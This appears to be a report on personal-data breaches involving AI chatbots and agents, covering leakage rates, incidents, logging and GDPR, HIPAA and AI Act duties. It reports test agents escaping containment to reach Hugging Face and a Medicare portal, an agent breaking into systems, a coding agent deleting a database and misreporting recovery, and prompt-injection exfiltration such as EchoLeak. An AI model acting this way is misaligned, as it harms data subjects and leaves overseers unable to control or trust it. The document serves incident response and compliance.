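A famous book is close to the easiest text for a model to reproduce, because copies and quotations of it appear all over the internet. A patient's summary might appear in the training data only once, so a general-purpose model is much less likely to reproduce it. That is less reassuring for a model the clinic has fine-tuned on its 900 summaries, because developers often train on a small set of texts several times.

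A high reproduction rate can also be misleading. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) points out that a capable model will repeat almost any text in its prompt, at essentially the same rate whether or not the text was in its training data. To show memorisation, researchers have to compare training passages with similar passages the model was not trained on. The clinic company could do this fairly easily by writing invented patient summaries in the same style and checking whether the model completes the real ones more readily.

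The result of such a test would be relevant to whether the weights contain personal data. The EDPB's likelihood test for anonymity covers every person in the training data, so a low average extraction rate would not establish that the model is anonymous if one patient's unusual record came out every time. A successful extraction would show what an outsider could obtain, but the company would need a record of what the model had produced, and for whom, to find out whether an outsider had obtained it.

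### From a rate to a number of exposures

A leakage rate that sounds negligible can still produce a steady stream of exposures. Suppose the clinic's agent handles 200 sessions a day on 250 working days, or 50,000 a year, and sends something to the wrong person in 0.1% of them:

expected exposures = sessions × rate per session = 50,000 × 0.001 = 50 a year

An agent that runs 200 sessions each working day, with a 0.1% chance of an exposure in each, would average about one exposure a week. If sessions are independent and each has the same probability *p* of an exposure, the chance of at least one in *n* sessions is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. That is 18% for a single day (1 − 0.999^200) and over 98% for a month of 21 working days.

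| Rate per session | Clinic, 50,000 sessions a year | Large provider, 1 million sessions a day |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50 a year | 365,000 a year |
| 0.01% | 5 a year | 36,500 a year |
| 0.001% | One every two years | 3,650 a year |

The calculation for attacks also needs the share of sessions that contain hidden instructions. Anthropic has reported a 1% success rate for attacks, which PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes as a meaningful risk. At that rate, if one session in 10,000 contained hidden instructions, the clinic could expect one successful attack in 20 years and the large provider one a day.

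The expected number of exposures is correct even if they come in clusters, as they would if a faulty update affected everyone at once. The formula for the chance of at least one exposure is less reliable. For Claude Opus 4.6, a 17.8% success rate for one attempt would give 86% after ten, but the measured rate was still below 79% after 200, because some set-ups resist every attempt while others fail early.

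The 46% and 69% figures don't suit this calculation because benchmark designers, unlike in ordinary work, place tempting secrets next to every task, and some count a detail as leaked if it appears once in many attempts. A company would get a better estimate by checking a sample of its own sessions. If staff review 2,000 random sessions and find no leaks, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.15% (at 95% confidence), or 75 exposures a year.

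The company cannot tell from an estimate of 50 exposures a year which patients to notify. The estimate probably doesn't make the company "aware" of any particular breach under the GDPR either. But a company that expects about one exposure a week and has no way to detect them will struggle to defend its security measures to the AEPD.

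## What reported incidents show

Unlike experiments, which produce leakage rates, incident reports describe particular exposures in which an organisation had to decide whether to notify anyone. Few reported incidents closely resemble the clinic's, where an agent sent patient data to a stranger during its ordinary work. More often, an employee typed data into a chatbot, an outsider accessed an agent's stored files, or an agent got into someone else's systems.

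### Staff who gave data to chatbots

By August 2024, several Dutch organisations had reported breaches in which employees shared patients' or customers' data with AI chatbots, according to *Caution* (2024), a press release from the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP). Security Management, a Dutch trade magazine, republished the press release with two examples. An employee of a family doctor's practice had entered patients' medical data into a chatbot, against the practice's rules, and an employee of a telecoms company had entered a file that included customers' addresses. The patients' data ended up on the chatbot company's servers and could have been used for training, according to DutchNews.nl's *Dutch privacy watchdog warns firms that use AI chatbots* (2024).

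The city of Eindhoven reported a similar breach in 2025. *AI in the Workplace* (Westhoeve, 2026) attributes it to ignorance and convenience, not malice, and notes that its scope was unclear. The uploaded files included youth care documents and job applicants' CVs. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP) had been supervising the city more closely since March 2023, and breach handling was one of five things it monitored (*Reactie voortgangsrapportage geïntensiveerd toezicht*, 2024). Eindhoven therefore had more reason than most cities to look for such uploads, and other cities may have the same problem without knowing it.

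In March 2025, a contractor for the New South Wales Reconstruction Authority in Australia uploaded to ChatGPT a spreadsheet with more than 12,000 rows about people who had applied to a housing programme after the 2022 floods. The agency announced the breach in October, said it might affect up to 3,000 people, and reported no evidence that anyone had made the data public. State law requires agencies to notify the Privacy Commissioner and the people affected when a breach is likely to cause serious harm. An agency has 30 days to assess a suspected breach, starting when it has reason to suspect one, so the seven months between upload and announcement do not by themselves prove that the notice was late.

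| Organisation | Data entered | Notice |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch medical practice | Patients' medical data | To the AP |
| Dutch telecoms company | A file with customers' addresses | To the AP |
| Eindhoven | Residents' and colleagues' data | To the AP |
| New South Wales Reconstruction Authority | Names, contact details and some health information | To the Privacy Commissioner and the people affected |

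In all four cases the duty to notify fell on the organisation whose staff or contractor had entered the data. The chatbot company probably had nothing to report, because nobody had broken into its systems and it was not working for these organisations under a contract.

### Why the Dutch authority calls this a breach

The AP describes a breach as access to personal data that is not permitted or not intended. An employee who pastes a patient's file into a chatbot against the employer's rules gives the chatbot company access the employer never approved, so the AP treats this as a breach. If the employer's policy allows the chatbot, the AP says there is no breach, although the use is often still unlawful.

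Putting the same text on the same servers can be a breach for one company and not for another, because the GDPR's definition depends on whether the disclosure was authorised. The controller decides who may receive its data, and an employee who breaks its rules cannot authorise a disclosure on its behalf.

Entering a file of personal data into a chatbot can be a breach even if nobody at the provider reads it. The EDPB treats a misdirected attachment as a breach without requiring proof that someone opened it, and a chatbot provider that stores the text has likewise received it. The AP's press release says only that providers can gain access, and probably no human sees most entries. Whether anyone read the file matters more when the company assesses the risk.

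The AP's distinction is harder to apply when an employer has no policy, which the law firm Pinsent Masons says is the case in many businesses. Entering patient data is probably still a breach then, because having no policy is not the same as deciding to share the data with a particular company. It would be harder to call it a breach if managers had known about the practice for months and let it continue, because they would in effect have accepted it.

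An employer that tried to avoid breach notices by allowing every chatbot could face a larger fine. Processing health data without a legal basis can bring a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, twice the maximum for failing to notify. The AP tells organisations to prevent both breaches and unlawful processing, and suggests they agree with the provider that it will not store what employees enter.

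Employers have even less reason to try this under HIPAA. If the provider has not signed a business associate agreement, each entry of patient data is presumed to be a breach, regardless of the clinic's policy.

Under the Dutch approach, whether the clinic company has a breach depends more on whose account was used than on which model. When the billing agent sends a patient's record to the model provider under the company's contract, the provider is a processor and the transfer is not a breach. If a billing clerk pastes the same record into her private account with the same provider, it probably is a breach, and the company also loses access to the evidence. The company can ask the provider for prompts sent under its own contract, but the clerk's chat history belongs to her account, and she may have deleted it before anyone asks.

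The AP says that organisations must in many cases notify both the authority and the victims. The medical practice would have had difficulty arguing that there was no high risk. Health data get special protection, and an AP spokeswoman told the broadcaster NOS that "you no longer have control of it" once the information is in the system, DutchNews.nl reports. The telecoms company had a better argument, because a list of addresses is less sensitive and the recipient was an identifiable business with no apparent plan to misuse it. The AP did not disclose whether either organisation told the people concerned.

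### Stolen memories and an open database

In early 2026, malware copied the files of someone who used OpenClaw, the open-source agent that the AP had warned about. The malware was an infostealer, which searches an infected computer for passwords and other valuable files. It took configuration files, keys and memory logs, according to *Infostealer Malware Compromises OpenClaw AI Assistant Data*, an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents. The security firm Hudson Rock, which reported the theft, found that the malware had collected the agent's files in a broad sweep of the computer and had not targeted OpenClaw in particular.

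The agent's memory can hold a lot of information about other people, because it contains notes on whatever the user asked the agent to do. The keys may be worse, because a key to a mailbox or cloud drive gives access to data that was never in the agent's memory, and the exposure can keep growing until someone replaces the key. An organisation that counted only the people named in the stolen notes would miss others whose data was in the mailbox.

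OpenClaw runs on the user's own computer, and the volunteers who write it don't receive the user's files, so they are not processors and don't have to notify anyone. The GDPR also exempts individuals who handle data for purely personal or household purposes, so if the victim used the agent only to manage family appointments, nobody had to tell the friends and relatives whose data was in its notes. If the victim used it for work, the employer would probably be the controller and would have to assess the theft like any other breach, starting with whether it knew the agent existed. No notice to an authority appears to have been made public.

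The second case involved the central database of Moltbook, a website where AI agents post messages and reply to each other. In late January 2026, researchers at the security firm Wiz found that anyone on the internet could read and change the database. It held about 1.5 million access tokens for agents' accounts, about 35,000 email addresses, and private messages between agents, a few of which contained keys to other services. Moltbook fixed the flaw within hours of Wiz's report.

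Moltbook's operator was responsible for the email addresses, which belonged to the agents' human owners. If the GDPR applied, as it would if the site offered its service to people in the EU, exposing the addresses was very likely a breach. The researchers meant well, but the operator had not authorised them to read the data, and it would also have had to consider whether someone else had found the database first. Dutch practice supports this reading. The Dutch regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, received 688 notices in 2025 from organisations that had accidentally published personal data (*Datalekkenrapportage 2025*, 2026). Its inspectors also follow up tips about leaks that are still open, such as a web page where anyone can see a list of customers' orders.

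Since outsiders could write to the database as well as read it, Moltbook also had to consider the integrity of its data. Someone could have added hidden instructions to a post for every agent that later read it. The agents' owners might then have suffered breaches of their own mailboxes and files, without any sign of it on Moltbook.

California's breach statute protects an email address with its password, but it may not cover the access tokens, which it does not mention. A token does the same job as a password, but a company could argue that the legislature left tokens out deliberately. The private messages might have contained other items on California's list, but somebody would have had to read them to find out.

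A business whose agent used Moltbook might have learned of the exposure only from the news. A social network that sets its own terms and uses data for its own purposes is more likely to be a separate controller than a processor, so it would not have to warn a company just because the company's agent had posted confidential information there.

### A flaw with no known victims

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search an employee's email, files and chats. Aim Labs, a security research group, published it in June 2025. Like the attack on the clinic, it used hidden instructions in an email and an image address that carried the text out. Copilot retrieved the email, along with internal documents, only when the employee later asked about a related subject.

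Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said the flaw had affected no customers. The flaw put at risk any data Copilot could retrieve for that employee. This data was in the accounts of Microsoft's business customers, who were the controllers, with Microsoft as their processor.

The GDPR does not require notice of a flaw that nobody has exploited, because such a flaw has not led to any loss, alteration or disclosure of data. Microsoft's customers therefore had nothing to report or to enter in their breach registers. The result is the same under HIPAA and California's breach statute. Even the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers the security of digital products, requires manufacturers to report a vulnerability only once someone is actively exploiting it.

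Moltbook's open database differs from EchoLeak in two ways that justify treating it as a breach. Anyone who looked could read its data, and at least one group of outsiders did. To exploit EchoLeak, an attacker would have had to write a working email, get it past Microsoft's filters and wait for the employee to ask the right question.

The legal answer holds only if nobody used the flaw, so a controller should try to find out whether anyone did. "No customers affected" would be strong evidence if it meant that Microsoft had searched its records for the attack and found no trace, but very weak evidence if it meant only that nobody had complained. Most customers could not have checked this themselves, because Microsoft held most of the records of what Copilot had retrieved and produced.

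Suppose an employee in the clinic company's Madrid office had used Copilot before the correction, and the company later found an email with matching instructions in her inbox. The company would have evidence of an attempt, but not of a breach. The EDPB allows a short investigation at this point. If the records showed that Copilot had never retrieved the email, the company would have no breach to notify. If they showed that Copilot had retrieved it and then produced an image address containing patient data, the company would be reasonably certain of a breach and would have 72 hours to notify the AEPD.

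A California patient's claim for damages based on the EchoLeak flaw alone would probably fail. She could cite the significant-risk test from the Illuminate case, but the factors the court suggested include the duration and extent of the breach, so the court seems to have had an actual breach in mind. She would also have trouble learning that her clinic had used Copilot.

### Agents that entered other people's systems

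On 14 September 2026 the AEPD announced the first notice it had received of a breach apparently carried out with an AI agent. According to the AEPD's *Primera notificación de una brecha de datos personales causada por un ataque*, the agent looked for weaknesses in generic files and then logged in. It then searched on its own for vulnerabilities in the application and found one that let it open invoices and change personal data.

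The affected organisation held the data and notified the AEPD. The agent both read and altered data, so the event was a breach of confidentiality and of integrity. Although the intruder was software, the organisation had the same legal duties as it would have had after an attack by a human hacker. An agent that works fast may change more records before anyone notices, and the organisation must then work out which entries are false, perhaps by comparing them with a backup.

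Francisco Pérez Bes, the AEPD's deputy director, cautioned that the information came from the organisation's own notice and "will require further analysis", as translated in Markovic (2026), *Spain reports first data breach involving autonomous AI agent*. Most headlines left out this caveat. The use of a well-known language model did not mean that anyone had compromised the model or its provider, or that the tool was built for crime. Pérez Bes also said that one notice cannot establish a trend, though he took it as a sign that such attacks are no longer theoretical.

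In the Spanish case, a third party apparently used an agent as a tool, but nobody ordered the intrusion at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills got around their containment measures and reached Hugging Face's systems while looking for answers to the test. KC and colleagues report that the agents logged in with publicly visible user names and passwords and that, by OpenAI's account, they retrieved very limited private information. When Hugging Face disclosed the attack, it had detected unauthorised access to internal data and service credentials, and was still investigating whether the agents had reached customers' or partners' data.

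Any duty to notify a data protection authority would fall first on Hugging Face, as the controller of its users' data. Whether that duty arose would depend on what the agents had read. A named employee's password is personal data, but a key used only for connections between two servers may not be. No authority appears to have announced that it was notified of the attack. Hugging Face did tell the public, which a company can do even when the law doesn't require it.

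Markovic reports that Anthropic disclosed similar accidents around the same time. Its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations, after a configuration mistake left the test environment connected to the internet.

The Australian case became public in September 2026. On 18 June an OpenAI agent had entered a portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, while trying to answer questions about Australia in an internal evaluation. It opened unpublished aggregate statistics and saw internal file names, according to Human Resources Director's *AI data breach exposes gaps in Australia's government cyber defences* (2026). OpenAI said its models had accessed no patient records. The activity may also have involved three other sites, run by a national health institute, the New South Wales crime statistics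 bureau and Victoria's health department.

On those facts it was a security incident and a diplomatic embarrassment, but probably not a personal data breach, because a table of national spending identifies nobody. It might have been one if some totals covered only two or three people in a small town, or if a file name contained a patient's name. Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, would then have had to assess whether serious harm was likely, which is the test for notice under Australia's federal privacy law.

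OpenAI told Services Australia on 10 September, 84 days after the event, in an email to the agency's public inbox. The agency alerted the national cybersecurity centre on 15 September. If the portal had held named patients' records in an EU country, the agency's 72-hour notification period could have started with OpenAI's email, because it came from the company whose agent had caused the incident and left little to investigate. Waiting five days, as the agency did before alerting the centre, would then have missed the deadline.

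### Personal data in the intruder's logs

After an agent enters someone else's system, its operator may hold copies of what the agent read, because the data was in the agent's context window and the operator's logs may have stored every step. If another company's test agent broke into the Madrid clinic's database and opened 300 patients' summaries, the clinic company would have to report the breach, and the tester would hold unwanted health data about those 300 people.

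Under the GDPR, the tester is not the clinic's processor, so Article 33(2) does not require it to warn the clinic. Whether it is a controller is arguable. KC and colleagues would place responsibility on whoever set the purposes and means of the activity the agents took part in, and would also ask what that party could have foreseen. Weeks before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI had seen early signs that its agents could communicate and browse the internet without permission. The tester could answer that it chose to run a test and made no decision about any patient. That answer becomes much weaker once an employee finds the summaries in the logs, because the company then has to decide whether to keep them, who may see them and for what purpose.

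If the tester is a controller, it has most of a controller's ordinary duties:

- It needs a legal basis for keeping the data, and a further justification because they concern health. Keeping evidence for a legal claim may supply one, but training a model on the logs would not.
- It has to secure the copies and limit who can open them.
- It generally has to tell people that it holds their data within a month, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. It may have no way to reach the patients except through the clinic.
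- It has to delete the data when it no longer needs them, though preferably not before the clinic has found out what they contain.

None of these duties expressly requires the tester to tell the clinic that the tester's agent broke in. The GDPR was written on the assumption that the victim will discover an intrusion, or that the intruder is a criminal who would ignore a duty to report it. When lawmakers adopted the regulation in 2016, it was not obvious that a company might break in by accident and have a full record of the intrusion in its own logs. The tester would still be foolish to stay silent, since the clinic may have claims against it and a regulator would look at how it behaved.

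The tester can also cause a separate breach. OpenAI's agents left notes for each other in an outside file storage service, where agents working on unrelated tasks found them, along with exposed credentials. If such notes contained patients' names, the data would have moved from the clinic to the tester and then to a place that other people might be able to open. The tester would have to assess that second move as a disclosure of data it held, and the clinic might not know it had happened.

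California's rule that vendors must warn the data's owner immediately may go further, perhaps by accident, because it applies to any business that maintains personal information it does not own. Read literally, it could cover a company whose logs contain customer records that its own agent acquired from another company. No court appears to have considered this reading, and a judge might well reject it because the statute covers a breach of the data that the business itself maintains. HIPAA would not apply, because the tester is neither a covered entity nor a business associate.

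California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times. A ruling could clarify how carefully a developer must contain its agents, but it would not necessarily settle whom the developer has to warn.

### Exposures that nobody reported

An exposure becomes public only if someone notices it, recognises it as a breach, decides that it meets the threshold for notice, and reports it to an authority that then publishes the case. Many exposures never get that far. In 2024 people reported 178 data breaches within the Dutch city of Groningen, and the city passed six of them on to the Dutch data protection authority (AP), according to Gemeente Groningen (2025). The city may have been right not to pass on the other 172, since low-risk breaches need no notice, but a study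 of the AP's files alone would miss them.

National statistics do not separate out AI either. The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), received 39,407 notices for 2025, of which 25,189 concerned letters and 4,245 concerned email. It has no category for chatbots or agents. An employee's upload to a chatbot might be among the 4,074 notices marked "other", and an agent's misdirected message might count as an email. The AI chapter in the AP's report deals mainly with criminals who use AI to write more convincing phishing messages.

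Spain's single agent case is a small share of its reported breaches. The AEPD received 4,494 notices in the twelve months to June 2026, and monthly totals rose from 227 in June 2025 to 518 a year later, according to AEPD (2026). The rise should not be attributed to agents, because it began before the first notice that named one. Agents may have caused other breaches, though, since a company often cannot tell whether a person or a program used a stolen password.

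A country's breach count can omit even a well-known breach. After the ChatGPT fault of March 2023, the AP told the Dutch government it had received no notice about leaked data of Dutch users, according to a written answer to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament.

The cases that become public are also unrepresentative. Security firms look for flaws in popular products and publish what they find, partly to win customers. AI developers review their own tests closely and have the transcripts they need to do so. Nobody has a similar reason to look for a billing agent that occasionally quotes one patient's invoice to another, and the patient who receives it may just delete it. The shortage of public reports about such leaks is therefore weak evidence that they are rare. If authorities asked on their notification forms whether an AI tool was involved, they could at least count the cases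 that reach them.

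## What records an investigation needs and how long to keep them

The notification form that the EDPB drafted in June 2026 has no box for AI tools, but a company whose agent has leaked data would need good records to complete it. In the EDPB's *Template [2026] for personal data breach notification* (2026), the company has to state:

- when the breach occurred and when the company became aware of it
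- whether data got out, with a choice between yes, probably (without evidence), no (with reasonable evidence) and impossible to assess
- which systems, software and services played a part, and where they are
- how many people and records the breach affected, as an exact or approximate number or as one it cannot determine
- how high the risk is, and which method and factors led to that judgement

The company can answer several of these with "to be determined" in a first, incomplete notice, but not in the complete one. The clinic company could give that answer on Saturday for the number of Madrid patients. If the prompts never arrived from the provider, it would have to change the answer to "cannot be determined" and defend its risk assessment without knowing the number.

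An answer of "no" requires reasonable evidence. An empty log counts only if the software would have recorded a disclosure had there been one.

The EDPB also asks what a "record" contains, because 500 records could mean five facts about 100 people or 100 facts about five people. An agent's long-term memory may hold a lot about each person, so a count of patients alone would understate what a thief learned.

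### A draft with no category for AI

The June version is a consultation draft. Comments closed on 5 August, and the EDPB will then decide when national authorities introduce the form, according to its consultation page, *Template for personal data breach notification* (2026). It had apparently not published a final version by early December. The law firm Matheson (2026) notes that the Digital Omnibus proposal would let the European Commission adopt a common template, so the form may become compulsory across the EU.

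The draft lists 23 kinds of incident, from ransomware to lost paper, plus "other" and "to be determined". The clinic company could reasonably tick "data exfiltration" or "phishing / social engineering", although the email deceived a program rather than a person. Another company might choose differently after the same attack, so authorities could not count such cases reliably.

In *Contribution to the Public Consultation on the EDPB Template*, Tfeyl (2026), a Paris lawyer and external data protection officer, asks the EDPB to add three options to its template: disclosure in an AI system's output, data poisoning or another attack on a model, and unauthorised access through prompt injection. Tfeyl also wants a field for breaches that count as serious incidents under the EU's AI Act, which has its own reporting deadlines.

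*Public Consultation Feedback* (2026), an unnamed practitioner's comment, proposes options for personal data in prompts, in model outputs and in files that an AI tool kept too long. It also proposes an optional section on data flow, covering where the data came from, the path it took, who had access to it, where it ended up and whether anyone has deleted it.

The data flow section would probably help an investigator more than a checkbox for AI involvement, because it would show how an incident happened and how far the data went. The checkbox would let authorities count incidents.

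Adding questions also adds work in the first three days. Craddock (2026), in *Comments on the EDPB Template [2026] for personal data breach notification*, argues that the draft already exceeds what Article 33 of the GDPR requires. He points out that in the first days companies often don't know the root cause or which systems were involved, so he wants such fields to be mandatory only in a full notice. Making the data flow section optional would largely meet that objection.

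### Matching each question to a record

| Question | Records that help to answer it |
|---|---|
| When did it start and end? | Session identifier, the user or message that started the task, and the time of each step |
| Did data get out? | Tool calls with their parameters, and the destination, content and result of each outgoing request |
| Which systems played a part? | Versions of the model and standing instructions, the list of tools, and the permissions in force |
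| Whose data, and how much? | The context as the software assembled it, identifiers of retrieved records, and memory reads and writes |
| What do other companies hold? | The provider's request identifiers, and equivalent numbers from outside tools |
| How high is the risk? | All of the above, the attacker's instructions, and a dated risk assessment |

The record of the context is easy to get slightly wrong, because the software may shorten a long history before sending the text to the model. Separate copies of the email, the database result and the memory note therefore do not prove that the model received all three. The company needs either the final text or a list of its parts in order, with any cuts marked.

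Logs can use identifiers in place of much of the content. A log entry can state that the agent retrieved version 3 of patient 4471's billing record, without repeating her diagnosis. The version number matters because someone may correct the record before the investigation starts. For a memory search, the software should log the returned entries as well as the search terms, since the terms don't show whose notes the agent received. For a change to memory, it should keep the old and new text so that staff can undo a false entry.

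The parameters of a tool call can contain the stolen data, for example in the web address of an image. A company that logs only the name of the server discards that data.

Shared accounts can hide who started a task. If every session uses the same technical account to open the billing database, the database log shows only that "billing-agent" read 600 records. The AEPD warns that large numbers of machine accounts are hard to monitor. A company can trace database queries to individual sessions by attaching the session identifier to each query.

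Model providers generally return a request identifier with each answer, but the customer's software can easily discard it. If the customer can then give only a rough time, such as "Monday afternoon", the provider may have to search the whole account instead of looking for specific calls by their identifiers.

The AEPD recommends keeping a record whose integrity is protected. For an agent, this means that the surrounding software writes the log to a place the agent cannot change. Otherwise, an attacker who hijacks an agent with permission to edit files could make it delete the evidence or write a harmless-looking entry.

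### Running the agent again, or asking it

If an engineer gives the agent the same email again, it may not do what it did on Monday. Models usually choose each token partly at random, and the AEPD notes that one different token or a delayed reply from another service can change an agent's whole plan. By Wednesday the database and the memory may have changed too, and the provider may have updated the model.

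The AEPD suggests recording the inputs, the data passed between steps, and settings such as the random seed so that decisions can be repeated. A company with all these records hardly needs to repeat a decision, because they already contain the text it was looking for.

Reruns can still be a useful experiment if the company uses invented patients and blocks internet access. If the agent opens its memory in 18 of 20 runs, the company should plan for 900 patients. If it never does in 20 runs, the true rate could still be as high as 14% (at 95% confidence), so the result is a weak reason to leave 860 people out.

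Asking the agent what it did is even less reliable. In a new session, the model has no information about Monday unless the software supplies some, and it may produce a plausible account anyway. If the old context still exists, investigators should read it themselves, because the attacker's instructions in it could affect the model's answer.

In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin reported that Replit's coding agent had deleted his live database and told him a rollback could not restore it, but the rollback worked when he tried it.

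### What to save first

If data are still leaving, the company should stop that before it worries about evidence. It can often do both by cutting the agent's internet connection and pausing the agent instead of shutting it down. After that, a sensible order depends on how soon each record will disappear:

1. The running session. The context may exist only in a server's working memory.
2. The settings: standing instructions, tools, permissions and model version. Staff will want to change these within the hour to prevent another leak, which would overwrite the evidence of what the agent could reach.
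3. The provider's copy. It may last 30 days, but a request takes minutes to write and could take the provider weeks to answer. The company should ask the provider to suspend deletion as well as to send the prompts.
4. Data at outside tools and hosted agents. Some of these copies last only days, such as the search queries that Google Cloud keeps for up to three, and the customer may need the service's help to get them.
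5. Network records. Companies often overwrite these after some days or weeks. They can show the full address, the amount of data sent and whether the connection succeeded.
6. The memory store and its history of changes, before the agent resumes work or someone tidies it up.
7. The original email. A screenshot would not show white text on a white background.
8. The company's own logs. Someone has to switch off automatic deletion for the period in question.

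The clinic company starts its investigation two days late because nobody read the log entry until Wednesday. The session has ended, so the first item is probably gone. If the agent used Google's search tool, those queries may be available for one more day. The provider's copy of the prompts will be available for another 28 days, and the company should request it that afternoon, before reviewing its own logs.

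### A supplier that relied on its attacker

In its report on breaches in 2025, the Dutch Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP) describes a ransomware attack on an IT company. The attacker encrypted the company's systems and those of several customers. A forensic investigation found that the attacker had also stolen a lot of data, but there were too few log entries to determine which.

The IT company therefore estimated the size of the breach from the attacker's account of what he had taken. As a result, some customers wrongly assumed that he had no personal data about their staff or clients. An AP inspector asked for the forensic results and a copy of the message to customers, found the mistake, and told the company to send corrected information. More organisations and victims then learned of the risk.

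The AP reasons that someone who attacks a system for money is not a trustworthy source on what they stole. Its general rule for cyberattacks is that an organisation in doubt about the type or extent of an attack must assume the worst.

For the clinic company, the worst case is that the agent sent all 900 summaries. The AP's rule does not bind Spain's AEPD. The Dutch investigation had also established a large theft, while the clinic company knows only that its agent contacted a stranger's server with 40 patients' data in its context. It would still be unwise to tell the AEPD that only 15 Madrid patients were at risk on the grounds that no log showed otherwise.

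The hidden instructions in the clinic's email are better evidence than a ransom note because the attacker wrote them to make the theft work, before he had any reason to lie about its size. However, they show only what he wanted, which may differ from what he received.

### The record that separates 40 patients from 900

The most useful single record would be the full text of the outgoing request. It would show which patients' data the agent sent, whether none, 40, 900 or some number in between. If the agent sent the data inside a web address, the company's log would have captured them had it recorded the full address instead of only the destination.

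| Record | What it would establish |
|---|---|
| Full text of the outgoing request | Which patients' data the agent sent |
| Last prompt before the request | Whether any memory summaries had reached the context |
| List of memory reads | Which summaries the agent had opened |
| Size of the outgoing request | An upper limit on how much text left |
| Destination alone | Nothing about the number of patients |

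A list of memory reads would be almost as useful and much less sensitive. If it showed no reads, the company could plan for a maximum of 40 people instead of 900. If it showed that the agent had opened every summary, the company would have to plan for all 900, although opening a summary does not prove that the agent sent it.

Even a record of each request's size would help. Suppose a name, a reason for an appointment and an insurance number take up 100 characters, and a memory summary takes up 500. The data on 40 patients would then come to 4,000 characters, and the 900 summaries to 450,000. Many web servers reject addresses longer than about 8,000 characters, so sending every summary in web addresses would normally take more than 50 requests, unless the attacker's server allowed longer ones. A single short request would therefore be good evidence that most of the memory was not sent. It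 would not show whose data was sent, because 8,000 characters could hold 16 summaries of patients outside the original 40.

The provider's usage figures may allow a similar check. A model has to write out the text it sends, unless a tool attaches a file directly. At about four characters per token, 900 summaries would take more than 110,000 output tokens. If the company's whole account produced 20,000 output tokens in that hour, the model cannot have copied the entire memory this way. The usage figures contain no patient data, and the company may still have them after the provider deletes the prompts.

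A company that does not want to store outgoing text can have its software check each outgoing request against its list of insurance numbers and log only the internal identifiers of the patients whose numbers appear. This check would miss a number the agent had encoded or split up, so it works best alongside the list of memory reads.

### Full logs as a second store of patient data

Storage costs are no reason to delete logs. Suppose the clinic's agent handles 50,000 sessions a year, each with six calls to the model and about 80 kilobytes of text per call:

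50,000 × 6 × 80 kilobytes = 24 gigabytes a year

Storing 24 gigabytes costs less than a dollar a month at ordinary cloud prices. The company could save space by storing only what each prompt adds to the previous one.

The better reason to delete logs is that a thief who copies them can get personal data without having to trick the agent. A thief who copied a year of full logs would get 50,000 sessions, compared with about 12,000 from 90 days of logs. The logs may also hold data that the company has since removed from its billing database or the agent's memory.

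Encryption is more useful for old logs than for a working agent, because nobody needs to read the logs until there is an incident. If the company encrypts a log and keeps the key elsewhere, it probably doesn't have to notify patients under the GDPR, HIPAA or California's breach statute when a thief copies only the encrypted files.

For traceability, the AEPD advises companies to log the information that every reasoning process used, the sources it consulted, and the inputs and outputs of each outside service. But it also advises a "no log" policy for shared components and a strict deletion date for each category of data in each component. A company can follow both sets of advice by deleting the most sensitive parts of each activity's log first.

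### Record duties under the AI Act and HIPAA

The AI Act will require logs only for high-risk systems. *Article 12*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that companies can identify risks and monitor how the systems work. It lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as the start and end of each use and the people who checked the result. A company's log could therefore comply without showing what text its agent sent.

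Article 19 of the EU AI Act requires the company that supplies a high-risk system to keep the system logs it controls for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise (artificialintelligenceact.eu). Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for an organisation that uses the system (appliedAI Institute).

These duties were due to start in August 2026, but lawmakers postponed them. The new date is 2 December 2027 for AI used in employment, credit assessment and other listed fields, according to the National Law Review. It is 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The clinic's billing agent is probably not high-risk, but an agent that screens its job applicants probably is. From December 2027, the company might therefore have to keep six months of logs for recruitment and none for billing, although a leak from billing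 would do patients more harm.

HIPAA's Security Rule already applies to the billing agent in Los Angeles. It requires clinics and their business associates to record and examine activity in systems that contain or use electronic PHI, and to review audit logs and access reports regularly. It does not specify what each log entry must contain.

The Security Rule also requires organisations to keep their security policies, and records of any action or assessment the rule says they must document, for six years from the date each document was created or was last in effect, whichever is later. The same period applies to the risk assessments and notices that the breach rule requires.

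It is less clear whether raw audit logs count as such documentation. The rule requires a clinic to record activity, but it doesn't expressly require the clinic to keep each entry for six years. A cautious clinic may do so anyway, partly because patients can ask for a list of certain disclosures over the previous six years, including improper ones. For each disclosure, the list must give the date, the recipient, and a short description of the data and the purpose. Under either reading, a clinic doesn't have to keep complete prompts for that long.

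The GDPR sets no retention period for logs or the breach register, so a company has to choose one and justify it by the purpose of keeping the records. A period based on how long the company takes to discover incidents is much easier to defend than "we might need it one day", which would justify keeping everything forever.

### Deletion by the provider, and the ChatGPT order

A company that keeps few logs of its own may not be able to rely on its model provider's copy. The provider may not give customers a simple way to search it, and the copy is usually deleted after 30 days, so it would be gone if a breach were discovered after six weeks. A customer that chooses zero data retention needs better logs of its own.

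A contract can help with the first two problems. The clinic company could require its provider to suspend deletion on request and to deliver the prompts within 48 hours. The company would then have a fair chance of reading them before its 72-hour deadline for notifying the AEPD.

Providers cannot always delete on schedule either. On 13 May 2025, in the copyright case that The New York Times and other publishers brought against OpenAI, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to preserve all output logs it would otherwise have deleted. The publishers wanted to search ChatGPT's answers for copies of their articles, and they feared that users who had obtained such copies were deleting their chats.

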